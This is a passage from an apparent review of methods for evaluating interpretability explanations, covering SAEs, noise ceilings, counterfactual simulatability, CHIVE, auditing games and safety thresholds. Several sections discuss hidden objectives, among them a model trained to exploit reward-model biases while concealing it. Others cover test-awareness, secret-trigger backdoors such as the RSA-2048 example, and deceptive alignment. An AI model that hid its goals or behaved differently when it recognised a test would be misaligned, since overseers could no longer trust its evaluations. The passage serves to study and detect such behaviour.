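Interpretability researchers can run a similar control by randomising a network's weights. Sam Marks described an early attempt in the comments on a post by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Marks and two collaborators trained SAEs on the small model Pythia-70m before and after randomising its weights. The randomised network's features looked much worse. Most fired on over a tenth of all tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones fired on a single token, such as "man".

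*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model explained 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the explanations by fuzzing. In small models, explanations scored lower for random networks than for trained ones, but in the largest model the scores overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

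The explanations of the random networks could still be correct. Even with random weights, the token "stop" produces similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can find a feature for it, and "the word 'stop'" is then a true description that is easy to test. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network has learned something. Heap and colleagues found that they could distinguish trained networks from random ones by calculating the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is 0 bits if the feature fires on only one token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer as features became less tied to particular words, while in random networks it tended to stay low. They accept that SAEs may find something of value in trained models, but claim that average scores cannot show it.

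Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activation vectors built from known directions. Each vector had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 directions drawn from a list of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but one recovered only 43% of the true directions. The other three recovered just 7% to 9%, and almost all the ones they found were common.

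### Testing against explicit alternatives

Méloux and colleagues argue that false positives like the dead salmon's apparent brain activity are common in interpretability. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks from probes, SAEs, circuits, interchange interventions and maps of important input pixels. Correcting for multiple comparisons removed the false positive in the salmon, but Méloux and colleagues think interpretability has a deeper problem, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements equally well. For example, two separate circuits may each be able to do the same task alone.

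They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. The simplest alternative is that the same method would do as well on a random network. To test this, researchers apply the method to B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

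Méloux and colleagues used probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT and from 20 randomised copies of it. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies.

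With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so a probe has to beat every copy to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy does at least as well, p rises to 0.095. The sentiment result therefore doesn't prove that BERT's training added nothing, and the advantage over random copies did grow in later layers. Méloux and colleagues call a comparison with random networks a very low bar. It is more informative to compare an explanation with a rival that someone might believe, such as sentence length in the study of GPT2-XL or "the word 'stop'" for a neuron that supposedly fires on "don't stop".

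### A floor as well as a ceiling

The score of such an alternative can serve as a floor, so that an explanation gets credit only for what it adds:

share of the available range = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

An explanation that scores 0.60 when the ceiling is 0.85 reaches 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the ceiling. If a trivial alternative scores 0.50 on the same test, the explanation closes only 0.10/0.35, or 29%, of the gap between that score and the ceiling. Loss recovered and circuit faithfulness instead use a damaged network as the baseline, which is usually much easier to beat than a good trivial explanation.

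Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on real language models provide suitable floors. They trained ordinary SAEs and SAEs with some parts kept random. In the partly random version that did best, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The table compares the two kinds, with 1 as the ceiling.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE | Share of the available range |
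|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 29% |
| Automated test of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 10% |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 | −4% |

This floor may be too strict. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still get 36% of its squared length from training, and the rest of the SAE trains freely. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, variance explained fell to 0.58. The ordinary SAE covers 64% of the range above that floor, instead of 29%. The results show that these tests barely distinguish a fully trained SAE from a partly trained one, which is a weaker claim than saying SAEs are no better than chance.

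A paper that uses the formula should therefore state which alternative provides the floor and how uncertain the result is. This uncertainty grows as the floor approaches the ceiling. In the example with a score of 0.60, raising or lowering the floor by 0.05 changes the result from 29% to 17% or 38%, respectively. Using the best of many alternatives makes the floor too high, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If nine equally good sets of features get noisy scores, each has only a one-in-nine chance of scoring highest.

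In Han and colleagues' experiment, the natural ceiling is the score of a second network with the right design, and the natural floor is the score of a wrong design. In the layers where the wrong design scored higher, the floor exceeded the ceiling, and the test could not be used to identify the design. The gap between floor and ceiling was also narrow for the NLA trained from false statements, which rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA.

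Subtracting a floor can also understate an explanation's contribution if the explanation and the alternative predict different parts of the data. Suppose a language model explains 0.36 of the variance in a brain recording and sentence length explains 0.25. If the two together explain 0.36, the language model adds 0.11. If together they explain 0.55, it adds 0.30, but subtracting the scores still gives 0.11. Feghhi and colleagues therefore fitted the features jointly, which is the better method whenever the data allow it.

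### The case for prediction benchmarks

Supporters of brain benchmarks regard failures like these as reasons to improve the tests. Schrimpf (2020) describes progress as a cycle in which researchers build models, test their predictions against all available experiments and discard the less accurate ones. On this view, a model of something as complex as the brain need not be simple or easy to explain. DiCarlo and Yamins (2023), in *Let's move forward*, accuse critics of disputing the leading models of human vision without offering alternatives, and say the Brain-Score community is adding new comparisons. Golan (2023) points out that artificial networks make testable predictions for any input, including images designed for an experiment, and argues that the failures of particular models drive progress.

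Bowers, whose criticism prompted these replies, answers that researchers should develop models to explain rather than to predict, and that calling networks the best models of human vision leads people to play down their differences from humans. The disagreement is partly about purpose. The most accurate model is enough for forecasting a neuron's response, whatever its design, but finding out whether the brain has recurrent connections requires a test that distinguishes recurrent models from others.

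The experiments offer some support for the benchmarks. Han and colleagues identified the right network from the scores for most layers, and they suggest using natural images, more recorded neurons and stimuli chosen to separate particular designs. For example, testing whether distant parts of an image affect each other's processing would help distinguish networks with local connections from densely connected ones. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that training language models to predict brain activity poorly also reduced their linguistic competence, especially in grammar and meaning, even though they remained good at modelling the same text. Brain scores therefore seem to measure something useful, though this could be ordinary information about word meaning rather than brain-like processing of it.

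Better ways of matching a model to a brain may help too. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained copies of AlexNet from different seeds and predicted each copy's activations from another's. Linear regression did only moderately well in the middle layers because of the activation function, a fixed curve that each unit applies to its total input. The copies were close to linearly related before this step but less so after it. When the researchers undid the curve, fitted a linear map and applied the curve again, predictions improved and the scores separated different layers more clearly. Stricter one-to-one matching of units did worse on both counts.

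Thobani and colleagues conclude that a method can predict accurately and still identify the right mechanism. Han and colleagues used linear regression, so a better mapping might have prevented some of their errors. In the simulation, however, the method only had to separate layers of a single design, not distinguish between different designs such as ResNet18 and CORnet-S.

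## Predicting how a model will behave on new prompts

A chatbot may give different answers when asked the same question twice. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Unlike activations on a fixed text, which have almost no noise, sampled behaviour is noisy, so a true noise ceiling limits how accurately anyone can predict it.

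### The ceiling that sampling sets

Suppose researchers want to predict how often a model refuses each of many requests. They estimate its refusal rate on each prompt from K sampled answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of such measurements into two parts:

variance of measured rates = V + W/K

V is the variance of the true rate across prompts, and W is the average variance among single answers to the same prompt. V corresponds to the signal variance S in a brain recording, W to the noise variance N, and K to the number of trials. The highest possible FVE is therefore V/(V + W/K).

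If a model refuses about 28% of requests overall, and its refusal rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between prompts, then V is 0.04 and W is about 0.16. One answer per prompt limits FVE to 0.04/0.20, or 0.20. Sixteen answers per prompt raise the limit to 0.04/0.05, or 0.80.

| Answers per prompt | Ceiling on FVE | Ceiling on correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
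| 16 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

When the whole answer is a single token, researchers can avoid the noise by reading the model's probability for that token directly. Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero instead, because this changes the behaviour under study. The model would always give its most probable token, so one that now answers "true" 60% of the time would answer "true" every time.

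Accuracy has a ceiling too. If a model refuses a request 70% of the time, the best possible prediction for a single answer is "it refuses", which is wrong 30% of the time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises tests of models' explanations for treating a single run as definitive despite this randomness.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets someone predict a model's answer to a changed prompt. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to measure it for explanations in ordinary language. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answers that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answers that it is not hard to find.

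The researchers had a language model write related questions for each explanation, and discarded those that the explanation didn't help to answer. Precision was the share of the remaining questions on which the reader's prediction matched the explained model's answer. On yes-or-no questions about facts, where guessing would score about 50%, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect bad explanations. Precision was almost uncorrelated (0.01 to 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the models more predictable.

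These scores have no baseline without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes one and reports the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or 27%. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly built from tables of data about patients, employees or customers. In most of the datasets, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. Explanations improved predictions for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also compared predictions with and without explanations, using people and language models as readers, and its results were positive too.

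The formula uses perfect accuracy as its ceiling, but no predictor can reach that when a model's answers vary randomly. For two models, the researchers therefore sampled many answers to each question and calculated the gain of an ideal predictor that always names the most common answer. This ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The measured gains were almost equal, at 35.6% for Qwen and 34.9% for Gemma, but Qwen's was 46% of its ceiling and Gemma's was 38%.

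Most of the benefit did not depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so this explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Explanations could also mislead. For 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoids active intervention when the numbers are equal. But it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

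In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that makes their answers easier to predict. They planted cues in some prompts, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and tested whether a reader could tell from the reasoning that the cue had mattered. Training raised scores on this test by 35 points but improved prediction on ordinary variations of a question by only two points. Success with planted cues is therefore a poor guide to how well people can predict a model in general.

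### How CHIVE makes and checks its questions

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a test from odd behaviour that nobody had planted. Their automated procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. Sample 30 answers from a model to each of several thousand prompts. About 91% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and the rest involve tools or special instructions.
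2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Have an investigating agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the model gives 30 new answers, and a separate language model applies the fixed question to each one.
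4. Have a judge score how well these experiments support the agent's account of the cause, and discard weak investigations.

For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers because the input names misled it. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

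Each investigation produces up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They left out the claims in between, which removes most of the sampling noise. The difference between two rates near 50%, each measured on 30 answers, has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a change of 50 points.

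They also removed claims with a vague cause, claims whose result did not replicate when another agent made its own version of the same edit, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. They did not use the agents' written explanations in scoring because many were probably incomplete or partly wrong.

### What the predictors saw

A predictor received the original conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

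- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The predictor chose a stretch of the conversation and asked a question about it.
- An NLA, which turns an activation into text, described the activations at up to 32 tokens per request.
- An SAE listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with a written description of each.

The predictors could not change the prompt or the activations, since that would have meant running the experiment they had to predict. The table shows the AUC for claims about Gemma. The AUC here is the probability that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one.

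| Information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No predictor did better with a tool than without one, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma. It didn't help to allow more requests, show more tokens, or have Claude Fable 5 try to improve the instructions overnight.

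The tools did change predictions, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma had explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions mentioned this idea at every token of the explanation but never the surrounding program. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat it when shown the fragment alone. In another case, Gemma had filled in a missing channel name with "xqc", which it copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, one of whom uses that name, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

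The NLA's text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that the first caused the second for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the estimates of a predictor that had read the conversation raised its AUC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already available from the conversation. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

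The conversation-only predictor is a demanding baseline, but the ceiling is unknown. With 30 answers per prompt and the unclear cases removed, sampling noise should lower the score only slightly. However, Karvonen and colleagues point out that some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. The gap between 0.81 and 1 therefore doesn't show that the tools missed something they could have found.

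### Training models to predict themselves

The same kind of data can train a predictor. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model read one of its own conversations and a claim, then answered yes or no. On new investigations, both improved substantially and did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations, with AUC differences of −0.001 and +0.013 respectively. On the unfiltered claims, they were slightly ahead of Opus 4.8, by 0.015 and 0.033. Their advantage was largest for behaviour with vague causes.

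The improvement carried over to a different source of prompts, in which an automated tool had staged risky situations. The AUC there was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. It also carried over to planted cues, which the training data had not targeted. The models had to say whether removing a cue would change their answer. One kind of cue was a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and the other was a hint added to an exam question. Half of the cases in each test were ones where the cue had mattered. The approximate accuracies, calculated from the published error rates, were:

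| Model and cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" in almost every case. Qwen3.5-397B still answered "yes" too rarely after training, so its accuracy understates how well it could rank the cases.

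Models could have learned this by examining their own internal state or by learning how the target usually behaves. To find out which, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that either was examining its own internal state.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Before training, their explanations did not help other models predict the effects of edits. After training, they helped weak readers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did find gains, probably because explaining a decision about a short list of patient details is easier than explaining an odd mistake in a long conversation.

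*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reports better results for a related method. The method adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B, a separate role in which the same model answers questions about what it did or would do. Its training included some questions made with the CHIVE procedure. On new tests, such as detecting whether the model had lied under pressure or falsely claimed to have run code, the observer had an average AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an external model reading the conversation and 0.796 for an activation oracle. The CHIVE questions probably contributed little, since the observer had already reached 0.904 after the first stage of training, which didn't include them.

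Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper treats as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the model's internals. But both scored well below the external model, which was not trained on that data. They may simply have been poor monitors, so the gap between them and the observer is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears.

### Auditing games

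In an auditing game, researchers deliberately train a fault into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is have to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, created the best-known example. The version that later researchers used is based on Claude Haiku 3.5, and its training had two stages:

1. The model read invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, which are the models that grade answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
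2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases while hiding that it was doing so.

Besides noticing individual behaviors such as the chocolate, the investigator has to find the single objective behind them, which is to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their known errors.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier automated audits depended on access to the training data. An SAE helped only if its own training data included the invented documents, so it may have been little more than a way to search them. In 2026 they therefore trained an NLA and an SAE on general text only. They gave an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, different combinations of tools and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade its reports.

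Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the faulty model's training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations as it answered. Some of these descriptions referred to the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The NLA was not trained on the invented documents, but it began as a copy of the faulty model, which was.

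NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the first-stage data, because a search for "reward model" quickly turned up the invented study. NLAs helped agents connect the odd habits they found to a motive, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

The advantage is large in relative terms, but agents relying on an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought earlier rules had undervalued. They checked the new rules against their own grading of 22 reports, but the change favours tools like the NLA.

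### Why the two tests can disagree

NLAs helped in the auditing game but not in CHIVE, and both results can be right because the tasks require different information. In CHIVE, the cause of the behaviour is in the prompt. Any predictor can read it there but must work out which of many visible details matters, and descriptions of activations rarely show which. In the auditing game, the cause is a body of knowledge from training that ordinary conversations hardly reveal, so a single mention of reward models in response to a request for a recipe gives the investigator new information.

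Prediction tests and audits also score tools differently. Suppose a tool gives a helpful hint on one question in ten and an equally misleading one on another question in ten. In a prediction test, the two cancel out and the tool appears useless. An auditor studies one model at length and can follow up each hint with more questions, so one good hint may lead to success, while the bad ones only waste time.

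The auditing game may also be too easy a test of the tools. Karvonen and colleagues note that training a model on a narrow fault often leaves traces in its activations unrelated to the current prompt. An investigator can therefore look for concepts that seem out of place. Faults that arise naturally may leave no such traces, and even for planted faults, results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the model.

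CHIVE has the opposite bias, because it includes only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain. Samuel Marks, who worked on both lines of research, points this out in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the study. He considers the result evidence against the tools, but expects them to be most useful where experiments with prompts are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from causing serious harm only because it has recognised a test. Checking this with prompts would require a version of the test that the model mistakes for a real situation, which is hard to create when the stakes are high.

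NLAs have produced some evidence of this kind. Anthropic reports that they indicated the model was aware of being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests. Neither result shows that this awareness affected the model's behavior.

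Another defence of NLAs is that they suggest causes for researchers to check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which NLAs had pointed to the cause of a strange behaviour, such as a model answering an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without any information about activations, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, a model's first three guesses included the NLA's suggested cause at least 60% of the time. A researcher with a short list of plausible causes still has to find out which one is right, and CHIVE found no evidence that the tools help with that.

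## How much predictive accuracy a safety claim needs

Suppose a neuron's activation has a variance of 1 on ordinary text. One input in a million contains a trigger for dangerous behaviour, which raises the activation by 10. An explanation that predicts the ordinary activation perfectly but misses every one of these increases has an average squared error of 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001, so its FVE is about 0.9999.

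A high FVE does put some limit on such misses. If an explanation misses jumps of d standard deviations on a share p of all inputs, those misses alone leave p × d² of the variance unexplained. Therefore

p ≤ (1 − FVE) / d²

An explanation with an FVE of 0.8 could miss jumps of 10 standard deviations on one input in 500. Lowering this limit to one in a million requires an FVE of 0.9999, whereas the NLAs for Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8. The limit holds only if the FVE is measured over every input the network will ever receive. If jumps occur on one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing none, and an explanation that misses only the jumps then gets a perfect score.

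### Testing for failures directly

Researchers can also test a model without using an explanation, by running it n times and counting the failures. If the model fails on a share p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is 3. A run of n trials without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes three million. Even that bound may be too weak for a popular model, because a failure rate of one in a million would produce 100 failures a day if the model handled 100 million daily requests.

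The calculation assumes that the model gets the same kinds of input in use as in testing, and that it doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. Hubinger examined the second assumption in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (July 2023), where he separates tests of what a model can do from tests of what it would choose to do. Researchers can check for a hidden ability by training the model on example answers to the task, since this training penalises the model for holding back. He expects such tests to stay reliable until models are well beyond human level. A hidden intention is harder to expose, because a model that pretends to have good intentions already gets the best possible score.

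Hubinger's extreme example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is a model that behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a number that is extremely hard to factor. The model could easily check the factors, but testers couldn't find them to write the prompt, so no number of trials would reveal the problem. He concluded that judging a model's intentions requires evidence of how well its developers understand it, but he knew of no reliable way to measure this.

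### Turner's test and Hubinger's objections

In June 2023, the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed measuring understanding of a model by prediction alone. A government would give the developer hundreds of varied, previously unused prompts, and the developer would have to state the model's next-token probabilities without running it. For "In the year 2042, humans finally", the answer might begin with 4% for "unlocked" and 1.5% for "achieved". The developer could use other AI systems only if it could predict them to the same standard. Its average error in log-probability would have to stay within a fixed tolerance, and the average could give more weight to important prompts, such as attempts to turn the model into an autonomous agent.

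Turner expected that nobody could pass without learning a lot about the model's circuits. He thought even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters would probably take serious effort, and he welcomed the delay this would impose on larger models. At first he presented a pass as sufficient for deployment.

Hubinger repeated two objections from *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, which had already rejected tests of this kind. First, skill at predicting ordinary behaviour may not carry over to the dangerous case. Nobody can test that case in advance if its trigger is something nobody can yet produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Second, people can learn to predict a model without understanding it. They could study web text until they were good at guessing the next token, or train a similar model and watch what it does.

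Turner replied that his rule about other AI systems excluded the similar model, though he admitted that a system built from predictable parts may itself be unpredictable. He thought a developer could remove only some of the error by knowing about web text, and would need to know about the model's internals to reduce it further. He also doubted that training would ever produce a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger answered that nobody should call a model safe based on such a guess. He added that if a model were far better than people at predicting web text, the best way to forecast its behavior might be to assume it was perfect, and the details of its workings would hardly matter.

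Within days Turner agreed that passing the test would not be enough, and he kept it as one test among several. He still believed a model's exact probabilities reveal something about the algorithm behind them, but he accepted that many algorithms might produce much the same probabilities on 200 prompts.

Other readers described ways a developer could cheat. It could train the model to give dull, predictable outputs unless the prompt begins with a secret string, much as Volkswagen built cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests. It could also push the model towards simple word-pair statistics, then predict its outputs from a table of those statistics. One reader noted that the rule, taken literally, would allow the release of a harmful model if its developer could reliably predict the harm.

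The small number of prompts is another weakness. If a developer makes no serious mistakes on 300 prompts, the 3/n rule shows only that it would make them on fewer than 1% of similar prompts. But the test is also stricter than safety requires in one respect, because someone might have good grounds for believing that a model will never help make a nerve agent without being able to predict the probability it assigns to "unlocked".

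Turner also suggested asking for predictions after changes to the model's activations, such as deleting certain attention heads. This seems the better test, because knowing the statistics of web text is little help in predicting what a damaged network will do. It would still miss a secret string that none of the prompts contained. In March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of the whole proposal because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the scenario in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Hubinger's objections therefore remain unanswered for anyone who still expects the danger that made the test seem necessary.

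### The argument for 99%

In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues debated how much of a model an explanation must cover to be useful for safety. Greenblatt argued for about 99% of loss recovered, relative to a baseline of simple statistics of single words or word pairs.

To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose the statistics give a loss of 5.00, an older model 2.06 and a newer, more capable model 2.00. An explanation of the newer model that gives a loss of 2.06 recovers 2.94 of the 3.00 improvement, or 98%. But the older model does equally well, so the explanation may cover nothing that makes the newer one more capable or more dangerous. Greenblatt estimated that the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about this size. An explanation that recovered 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore describe only abilities that harmless models also have.

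Buck Shlegeris pointed out that GPT-2 small already gets most of the way to GPT-4 when measured against a baseline model with averaged activations, and he thought the standard might have to be "many nines". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found Greenblatt's point compelling but doubted that 99% was necessary. He expected models to be a large pile of simple rules that interact in messy ways, which would make 99% very hard to reach. He also thought that GPT-4's important advantages came from a few places where it is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, and that researchers could study those places separately. His best example of an explanation that holds across all text was for one attention head in GPT-2 small that discourages the model from repeating words. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered 30% to 40%. But Nanda thought that listing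 every feature in a model to prove that none is deceptive would take something like 99.9%, a higher standard than Greenblatt's.

John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, defended the figure in the comments for a different reason. He wants researchers to find a small set of variables that almost completely determines some part of a system. They can then rule out everything else as a direct influence, even if they don't yet know how the mechanism works. He considered 99% a reasonable everyday standard, with a higher one, such as 99.9%, where a lot of information is involved. If an explanation falls short, he wants researchers to study what it leaves out and repeat this until they reach the standard.

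The safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people who look for circuits already search for small sets of components, but that with existing methods they can reach 99% only by including a large part of the model. He suspected that networks really are that messy, while Wentworth blamed primitive methods. Shah also wasn't convinced that interpretability needs 99% to be useful, although he shared the pessimism about proving safety by listing features.

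Greenblatt's arithmetic fits the later result for OpenAI's largest SAE, which recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss but only matched the loss of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. But his argument sets a minimum for an explanation to be relevant, and meeting it would not show that a model is safe. In the example above, an explanation that is perfect except on one token in a million, where it raises the loss by 10, would still recover 99.9997% of the loss.

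Shlegeris and Greenblatt also suggested measuring explanations on tasks where a strong model clearly beats a weak one. On a set of programming problems, Greenblatt put GPT-4's score at 50% and GPT-3.5's at 20%. He would have been impressed by an explanation that accounted for a score of 40%, which covers two-thirds of the gap when the weaker model's score is the floor. He considered this far harder than anything interpretability had achieved at the time.

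### Scoring the worst case

In the comments on his proposal, Hubinger asked for guarantees about the worst case instead of an average over some narrow set of inputs. For the neuron that jumps by 10, the largest error is 10 however rarely the jump occurs, but the input that causes it is hard to find. A search establishes only that the worst error is at least as large as the largest one found, so a larger one may still exist.

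Interpretability might help with the search. Greenblatt proposed training a model to behave oddly under a rare, tricky condition, such as adopting a sad tone when a text contains incorrect code. Researchers who didn't know the condition would try to work it out from the model's internals and then write a prompt that triggers the behavior. Success would be good evidence that their method can find rare triggers, at least of that kind.

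Another option is to keep the average but give dangerous inputs more weight. If jumps make up 1% of the test set instead of one input in a million, they roughly double the variance, and the explanation that misses them all has an FVE of about 0.50 instead of 0.9999. Weighting takes little effort and would expose many poor explanations, but it requires examples of the dangerous inputs, so a secret string that nobody has thought of gets no weight.

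Hubinger also considered judging understanding after the fact. If AI develops slowly enough, developers might have to explain exactly why each past failure occurred. He thought this standard could be high enough to prevent later catastrophes, as long as people can recover from the early failures.

### Proofs from explanations

A proof can guarantee a result for every input without a search for the worst one. Gross and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for small transformers, assuming the worst case for whatever the explanation left out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend this as a way to grade any causal explanation, because more accurate explanations give tighter guarantees and simpler ones give shorter proofs. A proof also doesn't depend on the model behaving the same way in use as in tests.

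Assuming the worst case can greatly lower the accuracy a proof guarantees. In the networks Gross and colleagues studied, the part of the attention that depends on a number's position hardly matters. Setting it to zero changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993. A proof can't rely on that experiment, so it must allow for many small unexplained errors combining in the most harmful way. In one of the shorter proofs, omitting one refinement to the bound on these errors lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 0.70 to 0.35. Some cruder proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding of errors as a key challenge for the method, and they found it in networks with one layer and one attention head.

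A proof of a network's accuracy guarantees only an average, because it bounds the share of inputs that the network gets right. A guaranteed accuracy of 0.953 allows errors on up to 4.7% of inputs. Sixty-four random trials without an error would support the same bound with 95% confidence. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a proof would have to guarantee an accuracy of 0.999999, which the networks themselves don't reach. A proof also needs formal definitions of the inputs and of a correct answer. These are easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply to a chatbot's users.

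### Estimating rare failures from structure

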